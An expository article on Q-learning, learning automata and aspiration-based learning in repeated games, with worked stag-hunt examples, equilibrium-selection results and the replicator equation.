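# Q-learning and aspiration-based learning in repeatedly played games

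## Repeated games with fixed payoffs and what a learner can observe

Q-learning and aspiration-based learning are two families of rules for choosing actions in a game that the same players play repeatedly. Both suit players who know very little about the game. Young (2008), in *Learning by Trial and Error*, gives the example of commuters choosing routes to work. Each driver adds to the congestion and slows the others, but no driver can know which routes the others chose or how those choices affect his own trip. He can only try a route, note how long it took, and choose again the next day.

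Game theorists want to know whether players who all learn this way end up at an equilibrium, and at which one. Many classical learning rules directly adjust the probability of each action after each payoff. A Q-learner instead estimates the value of each action and uses these estimates to choose. An aspiration-based learner compares its payoffs with a standard and searches for a better action when they fall short.

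### The stage game and its equilibria

The stage game is the game the players face in every period. It consists of a finite set of players, a finite set of actions for each player, and a payoff function *u*ᵢ for each player *i*. The payoff function assigns a number to every action profile, which is a combination of one action per player. A player may also randomise by choosing a mixed action, which is a probability distribution over the player's actions.

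An action profile is a pure Nash equilibrium if no player can raise its payoff by changing only its own action. A mixed Nash equilibrium meets the same condition with mixed actions and expected payoffs. Every finite game has at least one Nash equilibrium if mixed actions are allowed, but many have no pure one.

The stag hunt is a useful test case because it has two very different pure equilibria. Two hunters each choose to hunt a stag (A), which takes both of them to catch, or a hare (B), which one can catch alone. *Aspiration-based Perturbed Learning Automata in Games with Noisy Utility Measurements. Part A* (Chasparis, 2025) uses the payoffs below, with the row player's payoff first.

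| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| **A** | 5, 5 | 1, 3 |
| **B** | 3, 1 | 4, 4 |

At (A,A) a player's payoff falls from 5 to 3 if they switch to B, and at (B,B) it falls from 4 to 1 if they switch to A, so both profiles are Nash equilibria. There is also a mixed equilibrium. If the other player chooses A with probability *p*, the expected payoff is 1 + 4*p* from A and 4 − *p* from B, and the two are equal at *p* = 3/5. When both players choose A with probability 3/5, neither can gain by changing, and each earns 3.4 on average, less than at either pure equilibrium.

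(A,A) is payoff-dominant because both players earn more there than at any other equilibrium. In a symmetric game with two players and two actions, the risk-dominant equilibrium is the one whose action does better against an opponent who is equally likely to choose either action. Against such an opponent, A earns 3 on average and B earns 3.5, so (B,B) is risk-dominant. A is the better choice only if a player is more than 60 percent sure that the other will choose A. Chasparis relates risk dominance to how much a player loses when the other deviates. The player's payoff drops from 5 to 1 at (A,A), but only from 4 to 3 at (B,B). This difference affects where learning rules with random experiments settle, because the experiments constantly produce such deviations.

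*Equilibrium Selection in Stag Hunt Games* (Carlsson and van Damme, 1991) uses the term "stag hunt" more strictly, requiring the safe action to give the same payoff whatever the others do. Here B gives a slightly higher payoff when the other player also chooses it, but the conflict between the better equilibrium and the safer one remains.

### Learning the stage game versus playing the repeated game

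In repeated play, the players face the same stage game in every period, with fixed payoff functions. The payoff from a given action can still change, because it depends on what the other players do, and they are learning too. For example, a player in the stag hunt may earn 5 from A for a hundred periods and then earn 1 because another player has switched actions.

Hart and Mas-Colell (2006), in *Stochastic uncoupled dynamics and Nash equilibrium*, use "action" only for the stage game and "strategy" for a plan that assigns a mixed action to every possible history of play. The repeated game has equilibria in these strategies, and they can differ greatly from the equilibria of the stage game. In the Prisoner's Dilemma with Chasparis's payoffs, each player gets 3 if both choose A and 2 if both choose B. If they choose differently, the player who chose B gets 4 and the other gets 1. B gives a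 player a higher payoff whatever the other player does, so (B,B) is the only Nash equilibrium of the stage game.

Suppose both players follow the plan "choose A until the other chooses B, then choose B for ever". A player who chooses B first gains one unit in that period and loses one unit in every later period. If players discount each further period by a factor δ, the later losses add up to δ/(1 − δ), which is at least 1 whenever δ is at least one half. Players this patient therefore gain nothing by choosing B first, so permanent cooperation is an equilibrium of the repeated game.

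Work on learning usually has a different goal, which is for play to approach an equilibrium of the stage game. A learning rule is formally a strategy too, since it turns a history into a mixed action, but it need not be a best reply to the other players' learning rules, and it contains no deliberate threat or promise. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the stage-game equilibrium is mutual defection, so a rule that leads the players to cooperate misses this goal even though it leaves both better off.

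### Three levels of information

How hard the task is depends on what the players can observe. If everyone sees all actions and knows all payoff functions, the players could compute an equilibrium and move to it. *Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium* (Hart and Mas-Colell, 2003) describes such a procedure for games with a single equilibrium, in which every player shifts its mixed action straight towards its own part of that equilibrium. Play always converges to the equilibrium, but the players need one another's payoff functions to compute it.

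A rule is uncoupled if a player's behaviour does not depend on the other players' payoff functions. It may still depend on their actions, which Hart and Mas-Colell remark are much easier to observe than the reasons for them. In *Uncoupled Learning Rules for Seeking Equilibria in Repeated Plays*, Talebi (2013) represents such a player's information as all past action profiles and its own payoff function. From these, the player can work out what its other actions would have earned. For example, a stag hunter who chose A and saw the other player choose B knows that B would have given it a payoff of 4.

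A completely uncoupled rule, also called payoff-based or radically uncoupled, uses only the player's own past actions and the payoffs that followed them. Talebi likens the game to a black box that takes the player's action and returns a payoff. The player doesn't know its own payoff function or even how many others are playing. Young's commuters are in this position. Under such a rule, the stag hunter learns only that A gave a payoff of 1 this time. It has to try B to find out what B gives, and doing so changes the payoff of the other player, who may respond to the change.

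Every completely uncoupled rule is also uncoupled, so completely uncoupled rules cannot achieve anything that is impossible for uncoupled rules. *Generalized Individual Q-learning for Polymatrix Games with Partial Observations* (Donmez and Sayin, 2024) studies an intermediate case, networks in which a player sees the actions of only some of the others. Players compute part of each action's value from the actions they see and estimate the rest from the payoffs they receive.

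### Classes of games

Hart and Mas-Colell (2003) proved that a broad class of uncoupled dynamics cannot guarantee convergence to Nash equilibrium in every game. Many positive results therefore apply only to games with a particular structure, and six classes of such games come up repeatedly.

| Class | Defining property | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-sum | The payoffs of all players add up to zero at every action profile. | Matching pennies: two players each show heads or tails; one wins 1 from the other if the coins match and loses 1 if they differ. |
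| Partnership | All players receive the same payoff at every action profile. | Both players get 3 if both choose A, 2 if both choose B, and 1 otherwise. |
| Potential | When one player changes its action, a single function φ of the action profile changes by exactly as much as that player's payoff. | Drivers choose among roads whose delays depend on the number of cars. |
| Weakly acyclic | From every action profile, some sequence of payoff-improving moves by single players leads to a pure Nash equilibrium. | Matching pennies with a third action, Quit, which always pays its user 2, while heads and tails pay 0 against it. |
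| Coordination | Broadly, players gain by aligning their actions, and more than one pure equilibrium exists; exact conditions vary between papers. | Two drivers choose which side of the road to use. |
| Polymatrix | Each player's payoff is the sum of its payoffs from separate two-player games. | Three players each play matching pennies with both of the others, using one action for both games. |

A partnership game is a potential game, with the common payoff as its potential. *Aspiration-based Perturbed Learning Automata in Games with Noisy Utility Measurements. Part B* (Chasparis, 2025) points out that potential games are in turn weakly acyclic. Every payoff-improving move raises φ, which takes only finitely many values, so a chain of such moves must stop, and it can stop only at a pure Nash equilibrium. However, a weakly acyclic game need not be a potential game. In matching pennies with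 Quit, the players can cycle forever through the four combinations of heads and tails, each move improving the mover's payoff, which no potential function allows. The game is still weakly acyclic, because from any profile each player can improve by moving to Quit.

The stag hunt is a coordination game and also a potential game. One potential for it has the value 2 at (A,A), 3 at (B,B) and 0 at the other two profiles, because a player who deviates alone loses 2 from (A,A) and 3 from (B,B). The potential is therefore highest at (B,B), the risk-dominant equilibrium. Yildiz (2024), in *Potential Games*, finds the same for games with many players and two actions, where one action pays a fixed amount and the other pays more as more players choose it.

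The outcome with the highest potential can be worse for every player than another outcome. Milchtaich gives two stag hunts with the same potential function. In the first, the potential is highest at the equilibrium both players prefer, where each gets 3. In the second, it is highest at the safe equilibrium, where each gets 0, although each would get 1 at the other equilibrium. This can happen because the potential reflects only how players' moves change their own payoffs, and not how those moves affect anyone else.

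Some results for two-player zero-sum games extend to polymatrix games with more players, which are made up of separate two-player games. A polymatrix game is zero-sum if all players' payoffs add up to zero, even if the payoffs in each two-player game do not. Cai, Candogan and colleagues show in *Zero-sum Polymatrix Games* that linear programming finds a Nash equilibrium in such games, as it does with two players. But a player's payoff can differ between equilibria, unlike in a two-player zero-sum game. One of their three-player examples has an equilibrium with payoffs of −1, 0 and 1 and another where everyone gets 0.

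Knowing the class of a game can also help a learner. Hart and Mas-Colell note that in a two-player zero-sum game, a player can infer the other's payoff function from their own.

### What it means to reach an equilibrium

The strongest claim in common use is almost sure convergence. For pure equilibria, Hart and Mas-Colell take this to mean that, with probability one, the players play a pure Nash equilibrium in every period from some point on. At a mixed equilibrium the actions keep varying, so it is the probabilities with which players choose them that must converge to the equilibrium probabilities. For some Q-learning rules the limit is a quantal response equilibrium, where players make smoothed rather than exact best responses.

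Convergence of time averages is a weaker property, requiring only that the frequencies of actions over all periods so far approach an equilibrium. Talebi warns that play at any given time, or even over a finite stretch of time, may be far from equilibrium. Suppose two stag hunters play (A,A) for three periods, then (B,B) for two, and repeat this forever. Each chooses A in 3/5 of all periods, the same frequency as in the mixed equilibrium. But their actions always match, whereas under independent randomisation they would match only 52 percent of the time, and they earn 4.6 on average instead of 3.4. A result about each player's own frequencies (the marginal distributions) is therefore less informative than one about the frequencies of whole action profiles (the joint distribution).

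Play generally cannot settle for good under rules with permanent random experiments, so researchers ask how much of the time the players spend at equilibrium. Young defines a property as holding at least a share *r* of the time if, with probability one, the lower limit of the fraction of periods in which it holds is at least *r*. In a typical theorem, for any small ε, play is at a pure Nash equilibrium at least 1 − ε of the time if experiments are rare enough. The players may leave equilibrium infinitely often, provided that they soon return. A related notion is the stochastically stable state, whose long-run probability does not vanish as the rate of experiments or mistakes goes to zero.

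Players can spend nearly all periods at an equilibrium without their time averages converging to an equilibrium. Suppose the stag hunters alternate between long spells at (A,A) and long spells at (B,B), spending half their time at each. They are almost always at a pure equilibrium, but each chooses A half the time overall, and the best reply to that frequency is B. None of these definitions limits the waiting time, so a rule can satisfy them and still be too slow to be useful.

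### What a player carries from one period to the next

Chasparis sorts payoff-based rules for finite games with fixed payoffs into discrete-time replicator dynamics, learning automata, Q-learning and aspiration-based learning. In replicator dynamics and learning automata, the player stores a probability for each action and adjusts it directly in response to each payoff. In individual Q-learning, the player stores an estimated value for each of its own actions and derives its choice probabilities from those estimates. Aspiration-based learning centers on a payoff standard, which is sometimes tied to a particular action. In Young's rule, the player stores a benchmark action, the payoff it expects from that action, and a "mood" that governs how it searches. A rule can combine categories, as Chasparis's own scheme does by using both action probabilities and an aspiration level.

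The learning rules respond differently to a single bad period in the stag hunt. Suppose a player chooses A and receives 1 because the other chose B. Under the probability-update scheme that Chasparis builds on, any positive payoff reinforces the action that produced it, so A becomes slightly more likely, by a fifth as much as if the payoff had been 5. A Q-learner who valued A at 5, and who moves its estimate a tenth of the way towards each new payoff, lowers that value to 4.6 and leaves its estimate for B unchanged. An aspiration-based learner with a standard of 4 finds the payoff of 1 unsatisfactory, so it has a reason to look for something better.

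## Learning by adjusting action probabilities

After each period, a player who follows a probability-update scheme raises the probability of the action it just chose and lowers the probabilities of the others. The increase is larger when the payoff is higher. Economists use such rules to model how people learn in experiments, and engineers use similar rules, known as learning automata, to control complex systems.

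### One update with different step sizes

Let *x*(*t*) be the list of a player's action probabilities in period *t*. Suppose the player chooses action *a* and receives payoff *u*. Write *e*ₐ for the list that has 1 for action *a* and 0 for every other action. The player then moves its probabilities part of the way towards *e*ₐ:

*x*(*t* + 1) = *x*(*t*) + *s* · *u* · (*e*ₐ − *x*(*t*))

Here *s* is the step size, and *s* · *u* is the fraction of the distance to 1 that the chosen action's probability moves. Suppose a player in the stag hunt chooses A and B with equal probability and uses a step size of 0.1. If the player chooses A and receives 5, the probability of A moves half the distance to 1, from 0.5 to 0.75. If the player receives 1 instead, it rises only to 0.55.

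Chasparis (2017), in *Stochastic Stability of Perturbed Learning Automata in Positive-Utility Games*, compares this update with several older rules, which differ mainly in the step size and the payoffs they allow.

| Rule | Step size | Payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| Cross | 1 | Positive and at most 1 |
| Linear reward-inaction | A constant between 0 and 1 | 0 or 1; extended versions accept anything in between |
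| Arthur | 1/(*ct*^ν + *u*), with constants *c* and ν | Positive |
| Erev and Roth | 1/(*V* + *u*), where *V* is the player's starting weights plus all its payoffs so far | Positive |

The rule is called "reward-inaction" because a payoff of 1 reinforces the chosen action, while a payoff of 0 leaves all the probabilities unchanged.

Erev and Roth's rule is simpler to describe in terms of weights. Ianni (2012), in *Learning Strict Nash Equilibria through Reinforcement*, pictures these weights as balls in an urn, with a different colour for each action. The player draws a ball, takes the matching action, and adds as many balls of that colour as the payoff. With 10 balls of each colour, a payoff of 5 from A raises the probability of A from 0.5 to 15/25, or 0.6. With 1,000 balls of each colour, the same payoff raises it only to 0.501. Experience therefore makes the player less responsive, which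 psychologists call the law of practice. In the Cross and reward-inaction rules, the step stays the same however long the player has been learning.

### The replicator equation

Any single update depends on chance, but its average has a simple form. Let *u*ⱼ be the player's expected payoff from action *j*, given the other players' current probabilities, and let *ū* be its average payoff, the sum of *x*ₖ*u*ₖ over all its actions *k*. With probability *x*ⱼ the player chooses *j*, and the probability of *j* then rises by *su*ⱼ(1 − *x*ⱼ) on average. With probability *x*ₖ it chooses some other action *k*, and the probability of *j* falls by *su*ₖ*x*ⱼ. Adding up these changes, weighted by their probabilities, gives

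expected change in *x*ⱼ = *s* · *x*ⱼ · (*u*ⱼ − *ū*)

An action therefore tends to gain probability when it earns more than the player's average. If the steps are small, many updates happen before the probabilities change much, and the random differences between them largely cancel out over any fixed stretch of learning. The probabilities then stay close to a solution of the differential equation

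d*x*ⱼ/d*t* = *x*ⱼ · (*u*ⱼ − *ū*)

This is the replicator equation, which biologists use to describe how the share of each type in a population changes with its reproductive success. Borgers and Sarin (1997) proved in *Learning through reinforcement and replicator dynamics* that a learning model of this kind converges to this equation in a continuous-time limit.

In *Attainability of Boundary Points under Reinforcement Learning*, Hopkins and Posch (2003) give the same expected motion for the rules with shrinking steps, up to an error that vanishes faster than the step. Under Erev and Roth's rule, a player with higher payoffs accumulates weight faster, so its steps shrink sooner. The equation for this rule therefore divides each player's speed by its average payoff *ū*, but it has the same rest points, where the expected motion is zero.

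At a rest point, every action either has probability zero or yields exactly the player's average payoff. All Nash equilibria, including mixed ones, meet this condition. But so does every pure action profile, because the average payoff of a player who always takes one action is that action's payoff. The probability of a better action stays at zero if it starts there, however high the action's payoff would be.

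In the stag hunt, let *p* and *q* be the probabilities with which the row and column players choose A. The replicator equation becomes

d*p*/d*t* = *p*(1 − *p*)(5*q* − 3) and d*q*/d*t* = *q*(1 − *q*)(5*p* − 3)

The five rest points are the four pure profiles and the mixed equilibrium at *p* = *q* = 3/5. If both players start with the same probability of A, they move towards (A,A) when that probability is above 3/5 and towards (B,B) when it is below. Players who start with even odds therefore tend to move towards (B,B), the safer equilibrium but the one with lower payoffs.

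The two pure equilibria are strict, meaning that a player who deviates alone does worse. Strict Nash equilibria are the only rest points that attract all solutions starting nearby. Ianni shows that if players are already near a strict equilibrium, Erev and Roth's rule follows these solutions indefinitely with a probability that approaches one as the players' prior experience grows. This does not hold for the Cross rule, whose constant step leaves a lasting chance of departing from the solutions.

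### How players lock into a profile that is not an equilibrium

Under the replicator equation, play moves away from a pure profile that isn't a Nash equilibrium if every action has at least a small probability. A learner with a constant step size can still end up at such a profile, because repeating an action makes the alternatives less likely even when they would give higher payoffs.

Suppose two players in a stag hunt each have a step size of 0.1 and start out equally likely to choose A or B. In the first round, the row player chooses A and receives 1, while the column player chooses B and receives 3. Either player would have earned more by switching alone, since the row player would have received 4 from B and the column player 5 from A. But neither has learned this, and both payoffs are positive, so each player becomes more likely to repeat its action.

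As long as they repeat this profile, the row player's probability of choosing B shrinks by a factor of 0.9 each period, from 50 percent to 45, then 40.5, and to about 0.26 percent after 50 periods. The column player's probability of choosing A shrinks faster, by a factor of 0.7, because its payoff is higher. The chance that the row player never deviates is the infinite product

(1 − 0.5)(1 − 0.5 · 0.9)(1 − 0.5 · 0.9²) …

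Such an infinite product is positive exactly when the deviation probabilities have a finite sum. For the row player, they add up to 0.5/0.1 = 5, and the product is about 0.0028. The corresponding product for the column player is about 0.134, so the chance that both play (A,B) in every period is about 1 in 2,700. If they first drift towards this profile, the chance that they never leave it from then on grows quickly. It is about 25 percent once the row player chooses A and the column player chooses B with probability 0.9 each.

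Chasparis proves a more general result for constant steps and positive payoffs. If *s* · *u* is always below 1, players who don't experiment at random settle on a single action profile and repeat it forever, with probability one. This happens even in games without a pure Nash equilibrium. In matching pennies with a payoff of 3 for winning and 1 for losing, for example, each player eventually shows the same face in every period, although the loser could win by turning over their coin.

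Smaller steps make such accidents rarer but also slow all other learning. If the step is halved to 0.05, the chance of playing (A,B) from the start and never leaving it falls to about one in six million.

A step that shrinks fast enough can prevent the problem. Suppose a row player using Erev and Roth's rule starts with a weight of 10 on each action and keeps receiving 1 from A. After *n* repetitions it chooses B with probability 10/(20 + *n*). These probabilities add up to infinity, so the player is certain to try B again eventually. Hopkins and Posch proved that players who start with positive weights on all actions converge with probability zero to any given rest point that is not a Nash equilibrium. They also pointed out that several earlier arguments for this conclusion relied on theorems that do not apply at pure profiles.

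Under Arthur's rule, whether a player can settle on one action forever depends on the parameters. With ν = 1, a player who keeps receiving *u* from one action deviates with a probability that falls roughly like *n* raised to the power −*u*/*c*. The sum of these probabilities is finite if *u* is greater than *c*, so the player may never deviate. This matches a result by Posch, described in *Stochastic Stability Analysis of Perturbed Learning Automata with Constant Step-Size* (Chasparis, 2017), that with ν = 1 the rule avoids pure profiles that are not equilibria if *c* exceeds every payoff. Choosing *c* safely therefore requires knowing an upper bound on the payoffs. Erev and Roth's rule needs no such bound, but it makes experienced players very slow to respond if the game changes.

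### Random choices that break the lock

Perturbed learning automata keep a constant step but add occasional random choices. In each period, a player draws its action from its probabilities *x*(*t*) with probability 1 − λ, and with a small probability λ picks one of its actions uniformly at random. It then applies the usual update to the action it took. A player with two actions and λ = 0.01 therefore tries each action at least 0.5 percent of the time, even if that action's probability in *x*(*t*) has fallen to zero.

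One such random choice can move stag hunters stuck at (A,B) to (B,B). If the row player tries B, it receives 4, and its probability of choosing B rises from 0 to 0.4. If the column player stays with B and neither player makes another random choice, the row player settles on B with a probability of at least 98 percent. By contrast, a random choice of A at (B,B) yields only 1 and raises the probability of A to just 0.1. In 77 percent of cases, the player never chooses A again without another random choice.

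Chasparis's main theorem extends this contrast to a class of coordination games with any number of players and actions. The class contains the positive-payoff games in which no player's best reply lowers another player's payoff. As λ and the step size go to zero, every stochastically stable state is a pure Nash equilibrium, with each player's probabilities concentrated on its equilibrium action, so the players spend almost all their time at pure equilibria in the long run. If the step size stays fixed, every pure profile keeps some share of the players' time even as λ goes to zero, because a random choice can always set off a run of play that locks the players into that profile.

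The stag hunt meets the theorem's condition. At (A,B), the row player's best reply raises the column player's payoff from 3 to 4, and the column player's best reply raises the row player's from 1 to 5. The Prisoner's Dilemma does not meet the condition, because when both players play A, a player who switches to B cuts the other's payoff from 3 to 1.

The theorem shows only that the stable states are among the pure equilibria, so it does not guarantee (A,A). Chasparis noted in 2025 that it also does not determine how often each equilibrium appears.

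The calculation behind the theorem even gives (B,B) as the long-run outcome. Chasparis gives every move by a single player a resistance of 1/*u*, divided by the step size, where *u* is the mover's payoff after the move. For each profile, he finds the set of moves with the lowest total resistance that leads to it from all the others. The profile with the lowest total is the predicted long-run outcome. Leaving out the step size, which is the same for every move, the resistances for (B,B) are 1/3 for leaving (A,A) and 1/4 for leaving each of the two mismatched profiles, for a total of 5/6. For (A,A), they are 1 for leaving (B,B) and 1/5 for leaving each mismatched profile, for a total of 7/5. (B,B) is hard to leave because a player who tries A alone there earns very little.

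These resistances are only a rough guide because they are based on the chance that a player repeats its new action without interruption. When the row player tries B at (A,B), that chance is only 14 percent, but its chance of settling on B is at least 98 percent because it can go back to A for a few periods and still end up at B. The formula therefore greatly understates how easily players make moves that improve their payoffs. The theorem's proof has the same weakness because it uses the same resistances, although the theorem's conclusion agrees with the numbers for the stag hunt.

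Play can also reach the best equilibrium. In a simulation, Chasparis placed six nodes in a ring and let each choose links to its two neighbours. A node gained 1 for every other node with a path to it and lost 0.5 for each of its own links. With λ and the step both at 0.005, the nodes formed a one-way circle, the equilibrium that gives every node its highest possible payoff. The simulation covers only one game and one pair of settings, and less efficient networks would also have been consistent with the theorem.

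### Zero-sum, identical-interest and potential games

For learning automata without random choices, the strongest positive results are for partnership games, also called identical-interest games. The replicator equation explains why. When one player's probabilities follow this equation and the others' stay fixed, the player's average payoff rises at a rate equal to the variance of its expected payoffs across its actions. This rate is positive unless all the actions the player uses earn the same.

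If all players share one payoff, each player's adjustment raises that payoff, and these increases add up. The same is true of the potential φ in a potential game, because φ changes in step with the payoff of the player who switches action. The expected value of φ therefore rises until the probabilities reach a rest point, so the differential equation cannot cycle endlessly.

Sastry, Phansalkar and Thathachar (1994) studied the linear reward-inaction rule in games with several players. Chasparis lists their work among the results showing convergence to Nash equilibrium in identical-interest games with payoffs between 0 and 1. *Absolutely expedient algorithms for learning Nash equilibria* (Phansalkar, Sastry and Thathachar, 1994) studied a wider class of rules for players who receive random payoffs, do not know how these are distributed and cannot see one another's moves. "Absolutely expedient"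 rules raise a learner's expected payoff at every step in an unchanging environment. Such results depend on small step sizes, because with any fixed step size the players can get stuck in a profile that is not an equilibrium. Chasparis adds that the convergence proofs for identical-interest games cover only small numbers of players and actions.

Play evolves differently in zero-sum games. In matching pennies, let *p* and *q* be the players' probabilities of showing heads. Under the replicator equation, the product *p*(1 − *p*)*q*(1 − *q*) never changes, so the players circle the mixed equilibrium at *p* = *q* = 1/2 without getting closer to it. With a constant step, chance eventually moves them to a pure profile, and they stay there. Erev and Roth's rule does better because its steps shrink. Hopkins and Posch report that Beggs proved that players using this rule play a Nash equilibrium in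 the limit in constant-sum games, which are zero-sum games with a fixed amount added to the payoffs.

### Why mixed equilibria are hard to rule out

Mixed equilibria in a coordination game are also rest points, so a proof that players reach a pure equilibrium must show that they don't stop at a mixed one.

This is easy to check for the stag hunt. If the row player's probability of A exceeds its mixed-equilibrium value of 3/5 by a small amount *a*, and the column player's by *b*, then *a* changes at the rate 1.2*b* and *b* at the rate 1.2*a*. When both are positive, each makes the other grow, and random variation keeps producing such deviations. In a larger game, someone would have to find every mixed equilibrium and check that each is unstable in some direction. Even this would not be enough without a potential function or something similar, because the players might cycle instead of settling.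 With a potential, the check becomes a condition on its second derivatives, which Chasparis considers practically infeasible to verify with more than two players.

The outcome can also depend on what each player learns about the actions it did not take. Suppose two players each receive 2 when their actions match and 1 otherwise. Under Erev and Roth's rule, they reach a pure equilibrium with probability one, as Hopkins and Posch proved for partnership games. Funai (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning with Foregone Payoff Information in Normal Form Games*, lets each player also see the payoff its other action would have given and add a share of it to that action's weight. If this share is above about 65 percent, both players end up choosing each action half the time, which is the mixed equilibrium.

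Perturbed learning automata avoid the problem in a different way. Their constant step size makes players lock into pure profiles, so in any game with positive payoffs, players spend nearly all their time at such profiles when random choices are rare. This result doesn't require a potential function or a check of mixed equilibria. But locking in also keeps players away from the only equilibrium of matching pennies, which is mixed.

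Some automata can approach mixed equilibria because their rules prevent them from settling permanently on one action. According to *Adaptive Learning with Artificial Barriers Yielding Nash Equilibria in General Games*, the only earlier automaton proven to converge to a mixed equilibrium was Lakshmivarahan and Narendra's reward-penalty scheme, and the proof covered only zero-sum games. A reward-penalty learner adjusts its probabilities after penalties as well as rewards. The paper's own scheme keeps the reward-inaction rule but moves the chosen action's probability towards a ceiling just below 1, so that no action's probability reaches zero. For two players with two actions each, the long-run probabilities are provably close to a Nash equilibrium if the step is small and the ceiling is near 1. In games with two pure equilibria and a mixed one, such as the stag hunt, the mixed equilibrium is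 unstable under this scheme too.

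## Learning by estimating the value of each action

Under a probability-update scheme, any positive payoff makes the chosen action more likely to be played again. A Q-learner instead lowers its estimate of an action's value when the payoff is below that estimate, even if the payoff is positive.

Q-learning comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that studies learning by trial and error. Watkins designed it for a single learner in an environment whose rules stay fixed, where it finds the best course of action if the learner keeps trying every action. This guarantee does not hold in repeated games, because the payoff from an action changes as the other players learn. In *Individual Q-learning in normal form games*, Leslie and Collins (2005) adapted the method to players who see only their own payoffs.

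### The individual Q-learning rule

The player keeps an estimate *Q*(*a*) for each of its own actions *a*. At the start of a period, it turns the estimates into probabilities with the logit rule:

*x*(*a*) = exp(*Q*(*a*)/τ) / [sum of exp(*Q*(*b*)/τ) over all its actions *b*]

It draws an action from these probabilities, receives a payoff *u*, and moves the estimate for that action towards the payoff:

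new *Q*(*a*) = *Q*(*a*) + (α/*x*(*a*)) · (*u* − *Q*(*a*))

The estimates for all other actions stay the same. The number α is a reference step, which the player divides by the probability of the action it took.

The temperature τ sets how strongly the player favours the action with the highest estimate. At a given temperature, the choice probabilities depend only on the differences between estimates. If A's estimate is 1 higher than B's, the player is 2.7 times as likely to choose A as B at a temperature of 1, and 55 times as likely at a temperature of 0.25. Under the logit rule, an action with a slightly lower estimate is nearly as likely to be chosen as the one with the highest, whereas some other Q-learners always take the action with the highest estimate except for occasional random experiments.

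As Donmez and Sayin note, the logit probabilities also maximise the average estimated value plus τ times the entropy *H* of the mixed action. For this reason, game theorists call the logit rule a smoothed best response. The entropy is minus the sum of *x*(*a*) ln *x*(*a*) over all actions. It is zero when the player always takes the same action and largest when all actions are equally likely.

In Leslie and Collins's analysis, α shrinks over time, for example as 1/*n* in period *n*. Its values must add up to infinity so that the estimates can recover from any starting point, but their squares must have a finite sum so that the effect of chance dies out.

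### Why the step depends on the probability of the action

If a player chooses A with probability 0.9 and B with probability 0.1, and uses the same step size for both, its estimate for A adapts on average nine times as fast as its estimate for B. Abdallah and Kaisers (2016), in *Addressing Environment Non-Stationarity by Repeating Q-learning Updates*, call this the policy-bias of ordinary Q-learning. They fixed the choice probabilities of a learner with two actions, with rewards of 1 and −1, and compared its estimates over 1,000 periods with those of an ideal learner that updates both actions every period. The error was smallest when the learner chose both actions equally often and grew rapidly as it favoured one of them.

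In a game, this bias makes a player slow to notice that a neglected action has become better. Dividing by the probability removes it. If *u*(*a*) is the expected payoff from action *a* given the others' current behaviour, then

expected change in *Q*(*a*) = *x*(*a*) · (α/*x*(*a*)) · (*u*(*a*) − *Q*(*a*)) = α · (*u*(*a*) − *Q*(*a*))

The probability cancels, so every estimate moves towards its target at the same average rate. In *Reinforcement learning in games*, Leslie (2004) credits the idea to Fudenberg and Levine, who had suggested it for a related rule.

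The correction makes the estimates for rare actions noisier. With α = 0.02, the player in the example moves its estimate for B a fifth of the way to each new payoff. If the probability of B fell below 0.02, the step would exceed 1 and the estimate would overshoot the payoff. Leslie assumed that the estimates stay bounded, having seen no difficulties in practice. Donmez and Sayin cap the step at 1, which keeps the estimates within the range of the payoffs and starting values. The probabilities then stay above some positive minimum, so the cap no longer matters once α is small enough. But while the cap applies, the estimate for a rare action is the last payoff from that action.

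Abdallah and Kaisers propose a gentler correction, which repeats the ordinary update 1/*x*(*a*) times with the same payoff. For an action with probability 0.1 and a step of 0.1, ten repetitions move the estimate 65 percent of the way to the payoff, whereas dividing the step by the probability would move it all the way.

### Two rounds of the stag hunt

Suppose a player in a stag hunt chooses A twice, receiving 5 the first time but only 1 the second time because the other player has switched to B. The table compares a probability updater with a step size of 0.1 to a Q-learner with a reference step of 0.1, a temperature of 1 and starting estimates of 3 for both actions.

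| | Probability updater: chance of A | Q-learner: estimate for A | Q-learner: chance of A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.5 | 3 | 0.5 |
| After a payoff of 5 | 0.75 | 3.4 | 0.60 |
| After a payoff of 1 | 0.775 | 3.0 | 0.50 |

In the first round, the Q-learner's step is 0.1/0.5 = 0.2, which raises its estimate for A from 3 to 3.4. In the second round, the step is 0.1/0.60, or about 0.17, and the payoff of 1 lowers the estimate to just under 3. The same payoff makes the probability updater slightly more likely to choose A again.

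The difference arises because the learners compare payoffs with different things. The probability updater in effect compares them with zero. If all payoffs were 3 lower, its chance of A would rise to 0.6 and then drop to 0.52, although the game would be strategically the same. (The rule does not normally allow negative payoffs, because they can push a probability below zero.) The Q-learner compares each payoff with its own estimate, so subtracting 3 from all payoffs and starting estimates would leave its choices unchanged.

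The starting estimates still matter early on. If both were 0, the first payoff would raise the estimate for A to 1 and the chance of choosing A to 0.73. The second payoff would equal the estimate and change nothing. A Q-learner that starts with very low estimates behaves at first much like a probability updater, because almost any payoff exceeds its estimates.

Over a longer period, the Q-learner can escape from a mismatch that would trap a probability updater. If it keeps choosing A while the other player chooses B, its estimate for A falls towards 1. At a temperature of 1, its chance of choosing B then rises towards 0.88, even if its estimate for B is only 3. Its estimates always stay between 1 and 5, so at this temperature its chance of choosing each action is always at least 1.8 percent. At a temperature of 0.25, this minimum is only about 1 in 9 million, so a player with a badly mistaken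 estimate could take a very long time to correct it, even though its chance of choosing either action never reaches zero.

### Why the rule has no term for future payoffs

The original Q-learning rule moves an estimate towards the current payoff plus γ times the highest estimate in the next state, where γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. The second term matters when actions affect what happens next, as in the stochastic games reviewed in *Independent Learning in Stochastic Games* (Ozdaglar, Sayin and Zhang, 2022). In these games, the players' actions influence which stage game they face in the next period, so a player may accept a low payoff now to reach a better game later.

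In a repeated stage game, the player faces the same game next period whatever they do now, so the future term is the same for all actions. Suppose the other stag hunter always chooses B, so that A yields 1 and B yields 4. With γ = 0.5, the estimates settle at 5 for A and 8 for B instead of 1 and 4. The difference is still 3, so the logit probabilities don't change. The extra term also does not make the player more far-sighted, because a single state contains no record of past actions and so cannot reflect how the other player will respond to today's choice.

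The term also has no effect on average during learning if the player divides the step size by the probability of the chosen action. Each estimate then receives the same expected addition, which cancels when the player compares the estimates. Without the division, the estimates for frequent actions receive the addition more often than those for rare ones, and the discount factor can change the outcome completely.

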